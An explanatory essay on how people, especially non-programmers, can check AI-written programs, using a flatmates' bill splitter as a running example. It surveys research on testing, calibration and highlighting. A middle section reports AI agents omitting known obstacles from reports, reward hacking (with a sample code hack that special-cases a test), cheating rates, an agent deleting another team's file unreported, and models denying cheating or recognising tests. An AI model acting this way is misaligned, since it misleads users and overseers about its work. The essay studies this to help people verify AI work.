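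Panko warns that people are especially bad at noticing omissions, above all those caused by misunderstanding the situation. In one experiment, omissions made up 31% of the errors. The standing-charge error in the bill splitter is a missing step, so someone who checks the steps one by one will find that each is right.

Authors are also too confident in their own work. Panko writes, without giving percentages, that every study of the question has found overconfidence. In one unpublished study, people often said they did not see how their spreadsheet could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing it. Panko attributes this to people remembering the errors they have fixed and having no idea how many remain. An evening of fixing bugs with an assistant could easily make a user overconfident in the same way.

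### An error in a private spreadsheet

A spreadsheet error can survive for years when nobody else has the file. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national income had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, couldn't reproduce this from public data and asked for their spreadsheet. They sent it in 2013, and he found a formula that covered only 15 of the 20 countries.

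Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) calculated that these economies had actually grown by 2.2% a year. The faulty formula accounts for only about 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two figures. The rest comes from years that Reinhart and Rogoff left out and from how they weighted the countries, which gave one very bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their weighting.

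Anyone with the file could confirm the formula error in minutes, but economists can still argue about the weighting. Similarly, the missing cent is easy to confirm, while the standing charge is open to argument.

### What You See Is What You Test

Margaret Burnett, Gregg Rothermel and colleagues developed "What You See Is What You Test", a way for spreadsheet users to test systematically without learning testing theory. Users tick values that look right. The system works out which formulas produced each ticked value and colours the borders of those cells, from red for untested through purple to blue for fully tested. A progress bar shows how much of the spreadsheet the user has tested.

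Suppose the flatmates keep the bill splitter as a spreadsheet, with a formula that divides a bill equally if the flat was empty and by the nights each person stayed otherwise. After the user ticks the shares for an ordinary month as correct, the cell's border turns only purple, meaning partly tested, because no test has used the part of the formula for empty months. The user can see that something is still untested without understanding the formula.

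*Comprehensive review for common types of errors using spreadsheets* (2019) summarises the experiments with WYSIWYT, a system for testing spreadsheets. Users with the system tested more of the links between formulas, found more errors, worked faster and repeated fewer tests than users without it. But they still had to think of inputs to try, which Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues describe as a significant obstacle in *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (2006). The researchers therefore added a function that generates inputs, so that users only have to judge the results.

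The method also works for programs whose output is too long to check in full. In *Where Are My Intelligent Assistants Mistakes*, users checked how a program had sorted their email. They found its mistakes significantly more effectively than with unsystematic testing, and assessed an average of 117 messages in ten minutes. By also counting each judgement towards similar messages, the system could cover 623 of 1,448 messages from the same ten minutes of work. Someone with 5,000 renamed photographs could use the same approach, provided the photographs that the system treats as similar really are alike.

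The colours only measure how much of the existing program the user has tested. If no formula treats the standing charge separately, the spreadsheet can turn completely blue while the shares are still the wrong 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00. The user can also tick a wrong value by mistake. But a spreadsheet does show intermediate figures. An assistant could have the bill splitter show them too, by printing a line such as "Divided by nights: 90.00, including a standing charge of 18.00". This would give the user a better chance of noticing the problem than the three final amounts do.

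### Asking the user about disagreements

Lahiri's TiCoder system chooses its questions by comparing programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A model writes several candidate programs from the user's request, along with a number of tests. Each test consists of an input and a proposed output.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
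3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks whether the proposed output is right.
4. It discards the candidates that contradict the answer, then asks the next question.

To measure how evenly a test t divides the candidates, TiCoder counts how many pass it and how many fail it:

score(t) = smaller group ÷ larger group

If three candidates pass and three fail, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If all six pass, the score is 0, and the answer removes none of them unless the user rejects all six.

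Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from universities. (Lahiri, one of the researchers, later described all 15 as professional developers.) Each programmer did three short tasks, each with a different version of the assistant. Each task had five candidate programs, only one of them correct, and the programmer had to decide which one, if any, was right. The first version of the assistant showed all five. The other two first asked the programmer about two tests and removed the candidates that didn't fit the answers.

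| Version of the assistant | Correct judgements | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Asks whether a proposed output is right | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Asks the user to supply the output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% could be due to chance. Each percentage is based on only about 15 judgements, since each person used each version once. The extra questions did not make people slower overall.

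Supplying an answer was harder than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed output agreed with it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. On another task, everyone shown wrong outputs rejected them, but the errors were fairly obvious.

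A wrong answer to one of these questions removes every correct program from the list, so Fakhoury and colleagues say that users must be able to skip a question.

The study also used the MBPP tasks to simulate a user who always answers correctly. With a version of GPT-4, the first program offered was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and only 84% after five. These figures are an upper limit because real users make mistakes. Newer models also get more of these tasks right without any questions.

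### TiCoder and the standing charge

Suppose the bill splitter can read each line of a bill, and the assistant writes five versions of it. Four divide the whole bill by nights, and one splits the standing charge equally. All five agree on a bill with no standing charge. On a bill of 90.00 that includes a standing charge of 18.00, four give one answer and the fifth gives another, for a score of 0.25. TiCoder can then ask whether the shares should be 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the four unwanted versions, and the user doesn't have to think of the standing charge or read any code.

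But if all five versions divide the standing charge by nights, TiCoder has no disagreement to ask about. If the model splits the charge equally in one version out of 20, there is a 23% chance that five versions include at least one that does, and a 92% chance that fifty do. But typically only two or three of the fifty would split it equally, and TiCoder's score would put this question near the end of the list. A household assistant would do better to ask first about the disagreements that involve the most money, so that a difference of 3.00 comes before a difference of one cent.

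The form of the question may matter too. A user who sees only 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00 might say yes because the shares add up and look proportional. If the assistant instead showed both sets of shares and asked which is right, the user could see that the flatmate who stayed home pays 3.00 less in one of them. Fakhoury and colleagues did not test this form of question.

Their experiment also gives only indirect evidence about households. The participants could run and read the code, and they needed to, because the two questions still left three or four candidates. Someone who can't program would have to keep answering questions until the remaining versions no longer differed in any way that mattered. The tasks were also short benchmark problems with one right answer, and the researchers explained what each task meant. But a flatmate might find the questions easier, because they know more about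 the household's bills than a programmer knows about an invented task.

### What people say they do

Perry and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023) tested an early OpenAI coding model. Participants with access to the model wrote less secure code than those without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The model is long obsolete and the participants could program, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

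More recent surveys suggest that even professionals miss bugs. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. All but one had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 93% said an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't afterwards explain. The first figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, since a single bug was enough for a developer to be counted. Developers who said they read the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs, but users who can't read code can't do this.

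In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by vibe coding and compared three groups of 54: non-developers, novices and professionals. About 52% of the non-developers had used vibe coding for small scripts or automation, so many of them had probably made one-off programs.

All three groups had similar opinions of AI-written code and tended to agree that it can look right but behave wrongly. They differed more in what they did about it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only people who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

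The gap between the groups is smaller than this may suggest. In each group, the typical respondent agreed both that they test or review code carefully and that they usually run it once to see if it works, so some people may count a single run as careful testing. Being labelled a "non-developer" also no longer predicted behaviour once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much people had used these tools and how much they programmed without them. People who programmed more without the tools checked more often. All of this is self-reported, and people may exaggerate how careful they are.

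Other studies found similar behavior among people who build software without a programming background. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum discussions and similar sources, found that users often skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to the AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed sessions in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the assistant.

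### A direct test of non-programmers

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested how well people without programming experience can find flaws. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales. An AI had written and run the code, and the participants saw only a plain-language explanation of what it had done and found. At every task, Virk and Liu told them that the AI often makes mistakes and asked them to list the flaws. The three best performers were offered a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8 pay.

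The participants found many real flaws, including some technical ones, but they found none of them reliably, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task, the AI didn't consider holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, and most participants didn't notice, although they worked in marketing or sales. They were generally better at spotting a faulty step than a missing one, as Panko's findings on omissions would suggest. A user who knows how energy bills work could read "The program divides the bill by the number of nights" and see nothing wrong.

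Virk and Liu then tried two changes with 18 other people. They laid out the explanation in separate steps, and for half of the tasks they also listed two alternatives to each step. The clearest effect was on a task to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, in which the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original text, and eight of nine noticed it when the steps were separate. With the alternatives added, only four of nine did. Alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, and the groups were small, so the differences could be due to chance.

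Some participants found the alternatives too technical, and several wanted to see graphs or actual results rather than a description of the method. This supports asking about particular outputs, as TiCoder does. A question about whether to "allocate fixed costs separately" might confuse a flatmate who could easily choose between two sets of shares.

The study used an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, but it measured what people notice, which a better model doesn't necessarily change. A more important limitation is that participants read about analyses somebody else had requested. The owner of a bill splitter, by contrast, can run it on a bill they know, compare the result with what they paid last month, and hear complaints from the other flatmates.

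Two case studies from 2026 come closer to this situation. In *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, a primary-school teacher with no programming background built an app in Romanian for managing school trips. She wrote down what the app had to do, had the AI build it, tested it herself and got the AI to correct the bugs. The AI made significant mistakes, but she ended up with the app she needed without expert help.

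In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), a non-developer did about 80% of the testing and correcting of a larger app, and a developer did the rest. They followed a fixed procedure and describe the final app as bug-free. Both case studies involve unusually motivated people, and a team that tests its own app can't count the bugs it misses. The second team also had to keep looking for errors while the tool reported at every step that it had verified its code.

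## Measurements of assistants: whether their reports on their own work can be relied on

People miss many errors when they check a program, so they often depend on what the assistant tells them when it hands the program over. The assistant can give a probability that the program works (for example, 95%), describe what it checked (30,000 test bills passed), and list its assumptions (everything on the bill is divided by nights). The probability may be too high, the description may be false or incomplete, and the list can't include assumptions the assistant didn't notice making.

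### What it means to be 80% sure

Suppose an assistant hands over 100 programs and gives each an 80% chance of working. If 80 of them work, the assistant is *well calibrated*, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 60 work, it is overconfident.

An assistant can be well calibrated without identifying which 20 programs are faulty. A second assistant might give 80 of the programs a 95% chance of working and the other 20 a 20% chance. If 76 of the first group and 4 of the second work, this assistant is also well calibrated, and a user who checks only the 20 programs with low estimates will find 16 of the 20 faulty ones.

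The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell good programs from bad ones. Let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average of

(p − y)²

over all the programs, so 0 is perfect. For the first assistant, each of the 80 working programs adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and each of the 20 faulty ones adds 0.8², or 0.64. The total is 16, and the average is 0.16.

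Someone who always states the overall success rate r gets a Brier score of r(1 − r). The *skill score* is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on this.

| Stated probabilities | Programs that work | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all 100 | 80 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% for 80 programs, 20% for the other 20 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| 80% for all 100 | 60 | 0.28 | −0.17 |

If an assistant says it is 80% confident that a bill splitter works, the owner can't tell from that one program whether 80% was the right figure, because the program either works or it doesn't. The assistant's maker could measure calibration across thousands of projects, but only if it learned which programs had failed.

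### From token probabilities to verdicts

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration in models that are now obsolete. The models completed lines of code, wrote functions and repaired bugs, and the study mainly counted code as correct if it passed the tests that came with the task. Some confidence figures came from the probabilities a model assigns to each token as it writes, and others came from asking the model to judge its finished code.

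The token probabilities were poor predictors of whether code would pass its tests. Only 52% of completed lines with an average token probability above 90% passed. Across tasks and models, the average gap between confidence and actual success ranged from 9 to 73 percentage points. Asking the model for a judgement helped only in some settings.

A token's probability measures how likely the model was to write it at that point, which isn't the chance that the program works. If every token has a probability of 99%, the average is 99% however long the program is. Multiplying the probabilities gives 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000, so a long program gets a score near zero even if it is correct.

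A maker that knows how often its model was right at each level of confidence can correct the model's confidence figures. Spiess and colleagues found that this generally helped. They also had GPT-3.5 judge its own completions after seeing a few related examples, which raised its skill score from 0 to 0.15. For comparison, they cite a skill score of about 0.13 for the website 538's World Cup forecasts.

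Research from 2026 suggests another way to get a probability, which is to count how often a model's verdicts on finished programs are right. What a verdict means depends on how many programs were correct to begin with. With the approval rates that Wang and colleagues measured for HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 (87.5% of correct programs and 6.4% of incorrect ones), the chances are:

| Share of programs that are correct | Chance that an approved program is correct | Chance that a rejected program is correct |
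|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 12% |
| 90% | 99% | 55% |

If 90% of household programs are correct, more than half of this judge's rejections would be false alarms. A maker therefore can't apply a probability measured on contest problems to a household program such as a bill splitter.

Tambon and Papadakis treat the share of outputs that their judging model approves as an approximate probability that the program is correct. They suggest choosing the cut-off from benchmarks or from a set of similar tasks with known answers. The second method is more accurate but takes more work. For household programs, somebody would first have to collect a set of tasks that includes standing charges and refunds. Agreement among several versions can also raise confidence, but it helps little if the versions share a mistake.

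The probability also has to refer to something definite. "95% likely to work" could mean that the program passes its tests, or that it does what the user meant. The version that divides the standing charge by nights could be nearly certain to pass its tests and still not do what the user meant. A forecast about an event the user can check would be more useful, for example that nobody will have to correct a share in the next twelve months.

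### Leaving out what went wrong

In November 2026, OpenAI found that its newest models were more likely than their predecessor to leave problems out of their reports. Describing its checks accurately should still be easier for an assistant than giving an accurate probability, because the checks have already happened.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception", and lists among its highlights that the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Mowshowitz (2026) repeats this highlight in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Better testing by the models wouldn't have solved the problem, because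 the obstacles were already known.

Suppose the user points the assistant to a folder of last year's bills, and the assistant can't open it. The assistant invents some bills, tests the program on them and reports that all the tests passed. The report is true, but the user will assume the program has handled the real bills.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. A user can try something similar by asking the assistant to list everything it couldn't open, run or finish. The request takes one sentence, and a user without technical knowledge can understand an answer such as "I couldn't open the folder".

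### Cheating on the checks

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. If a test requires a bill of 100.00 to add up when all three flatmates were home for 20 nights, an assistant could pass it by adding two lines to the faulty program:

```python
if total == 10000 and nights == [20, 20, 20]:
    return [3334, 3333, 3333]
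```

The assistant can then truthfully report that the test passes, although other bills still come out a cent short.

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports more results from the test, including the highest cheating rate.

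| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. That makes at least 125 runs per model. A single case of cheating in 125 runs would be 0.8%, so the difference between Astra and Sol could easily be chance, but the difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for that. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

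These rates matter most when the assistant can't solve a problem honestly. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 programs have a bug that an honest test would reveal but the assistant can't fix. If the assistant cheats in 0.8% of those cases, about one of the 901 programs it reports as passing is faulty. If it cheats in 62.8% of them, about 63 out of 963 are faulty, or one in 15. So the user's choice of assistant can matter more than how carefully they read its report.

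The low rates may not fully carry over to everyday use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is in a test. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz repeats. Mowshowitz expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time.

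Instructions and examples also affect how much agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any work by others. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

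This matters for assistants that divide a job among several agents. If a testing agent catches the two lines above and sends them back with a complaint, other agents that read the exchange may learn the trick. It is probably safer to give the next agent only the request and the failing bill. The user can also avoid saying "just make the tests pass" and can hold back one old bill to try after the assistant has finished.

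Asking an assistant whether it cheated is a weak check. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The tests did not cover household tasks or models released since.

Efroni points out that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheats. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain deliberate shortcuts, designed so that software can detect when an agent uses one. That works for comparing models, but a household has no such software to check its bill splitter.

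User reports don't supply the missing evidence either. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified incidents from public posts. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and only 45 as test tampering. Users are much more likely to notice that an assistant has deleted a folder than that it has weakened a test.

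A user can rely more on checks that someone else can repeat. The test program can write its own log, and a separate agent can rerun the tests from a copy that the first agent can't change. The rerun would show whether the reported tests pass, but it wouldn't expose the two added lines unless the separate agent also tested other bills.

### Showing people where to look

An assistant could also point to the parts of a program it is unsure about. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty programmers at a technology company each corrected three short programs by an early OpenAI model, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability, and one had highlights on the tokens that a programmer was most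 likely to change.

To predict those changes, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs, with six working on each. The researchers highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
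| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Highlighting likely edits made people significantly faster than highlighting low-probability tokens did. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing, because the model often gave low probabilities to harmless choices, such as the name of a new variable.

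Such highlights probably couldn't do much better than they did in the experiment, because the researchers already knew what people had changed in these same programs. An assistant would have to predict the changes for a program that nobody has corrected before.

Even with good highlights, people can miss other errors. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character made the program pass every test, but it still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight missed the remaining error, about the same proportion as in the other groups. Those three finished faster than the people who missed it without the highlight, so they may have relied on the highlight too much, though this comparison involves very few people.

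When writing the bill splitter, the assistant may have little doubt about total × nights ÷ all nights, because that is the obvious way to code the request. But this is the line the user is most likely to want changed after noticing how it splits the standing charge. A maker with records of what people later ask to change in similar programs could predict this better from those records than from the model's token probabilities.

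A household also needs something other than highlighted code. The programmers in the study disliked a single score for the whole program, and one of them didn't "feel too much difference" between 80% and 90%. Some who liked the highlights still didn't know whether to delete the marked text, change it or add something, and they wanted an explanation.

### A report on the bill splitter

An assistant could give the user a report like this:

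> The bill splitter isn't finished, because you didn't specify how to split the standing charge and I couldn't open the folder with your old bills. For a bill of 90.00 that includes a standing charge of 18.00, with flatmates home for 30, 20 and 10 nights, dividing everything by nights gives 45.00, 30.00 and 15.00. Splitting the standing charge equally gives 42.00, 30.00 and 18.00. Which do you want? Until you choose, the program will stop if a bill lists a standing charge. I tested it on 30,000 invented bills without a standing charge, from a refund of 1,000.00 to a charge of 1,000.00, with each person home for 0 to 31 nights. The shares always added up, and each was within a cent of the exact amount. If nobody was home, the program stops with a message. The test log is saved next to the program. I haven't tested it on your real bills, with a fourth flatmate, or for a month when somebody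 moves in or out. The most likely mistake is a share that is wrong by a few units of money while the total still looks right. You can check it by entering a bill you have already paid and comparing the shares. The program can't make payments or send messages, and it saves each result in a new file, so you can delete a wrong one without losing the others.

This takes about a minute to read and contains no percentage. The list of untested cases shows when to be careful, such as when a fourth person moves in.

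The report depends on the assistant noticing that the standing charge needs a decision. If it didn't notice, the second paragraph would be missing and the rest would look just as reassuring. To reduce this risk, the assistant can go through a real bill and state what the program does with every line, even those that seem obvious. The standing charge then appears in the report even if the assistant has no doubts about it, but the user still has to read that line and object.

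The report should include the harm a failure would do, because the same probability can call for very different precautions. A 5% chance of a wrong bill is tolerable if the flatmates will compare it with last month's, but a 5% chance of deleting the only copy of 5,000 photographs is not.

### Too many warnings

Users may ignore such a report if every program comes with a long list of doubts. One programmer in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study saw a highlight every two or three lines and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". This is a good reason to keep the list short, but it is one person's comment on highlighted code, so it doesn't show how many people would ignore written warnings or how many warnings it would take.

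The assistant can rank its doubts by what a wrong guess would cost. Let q be the probability that the user wants something other than the assistant's default, L the amount that would go to the wrong person each time, and n the number of runs before anyone notices. The expected cost of guessing is

q × L × n

If there is a 30% chance that the user wants the standing charge split equally, the expected cost of assuming otherwise is 0.3 × 3.00 × 12, or 10.80, over twelve such bills. For the choice of who pays a leftover cent, even a 50% chance of guessing wrong has an expected cost of only 0.06. The assistant should therefore ask about the standing charge, but it can decide who pays the leftover cent itself and mention the rule in the program's notes.

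These probabilities are guesses, but they only have to be roughly right for the ranking to hold. The value of q would change the order here only if the assistant were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

The second objection is that an assistant can warn about a problem instead of fixing it, as some agents did in Deng and colleagues' experiment when they recognised a security risk but left it in the code. Writing "the shares may not always add up" takes less work than fixing the rounding, and it lets the assistant appear honest while the bug remains.

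The assistant should therefore warn only about risks it can't remove on its own. It can fix the missing cent without any information from the user, so it should do that and test the result. The energy company may change its bill layout, which the assistant can't prevent, so it can reasonably warn that the program may misread a new one. Even then, it would be better for the program to stop when it doesn't recognise the layout, because the user may have forgotten the warning by then.

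### When to ask, warn or call the work unfinished

An assistant should ask when the user knows something that it doesn't and a wrong guess would be harmful or hard to notice. The standing charge meets both conditions. The best time to ask is before writing the code, but questions that come up during testing are still worth asking. If the user doesn't answer, the program can handle the clear cases and stop on the doubtful ones.

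If neither of them can easily remove a risk, but the user can still sensibly run the program, a warning is enough. It should describe the situation and what to do in it. For example, "Check the first bill after you change supplier" is more useful than "results may be inaccurate".

An assistant should decline to call the work finished in these cases:

- A test still fails, or passes only because the assistant weakened it.
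- The assistant couldn't carry out an important check, such as trying the program on the user's real bills.
- A serious risk that the assistant knows about is still in the program.
- The answer to an open question could change what the program does in ordinary use.

An assistant can deliver a program while calling it unfinished. A user who needs the program only once can check the result by hand and leave the remaining questions unanswered, but one who plans to let it run unattended for years should get them answered first. The assistant often can't tell which the user intends, so it may have to ask that too.
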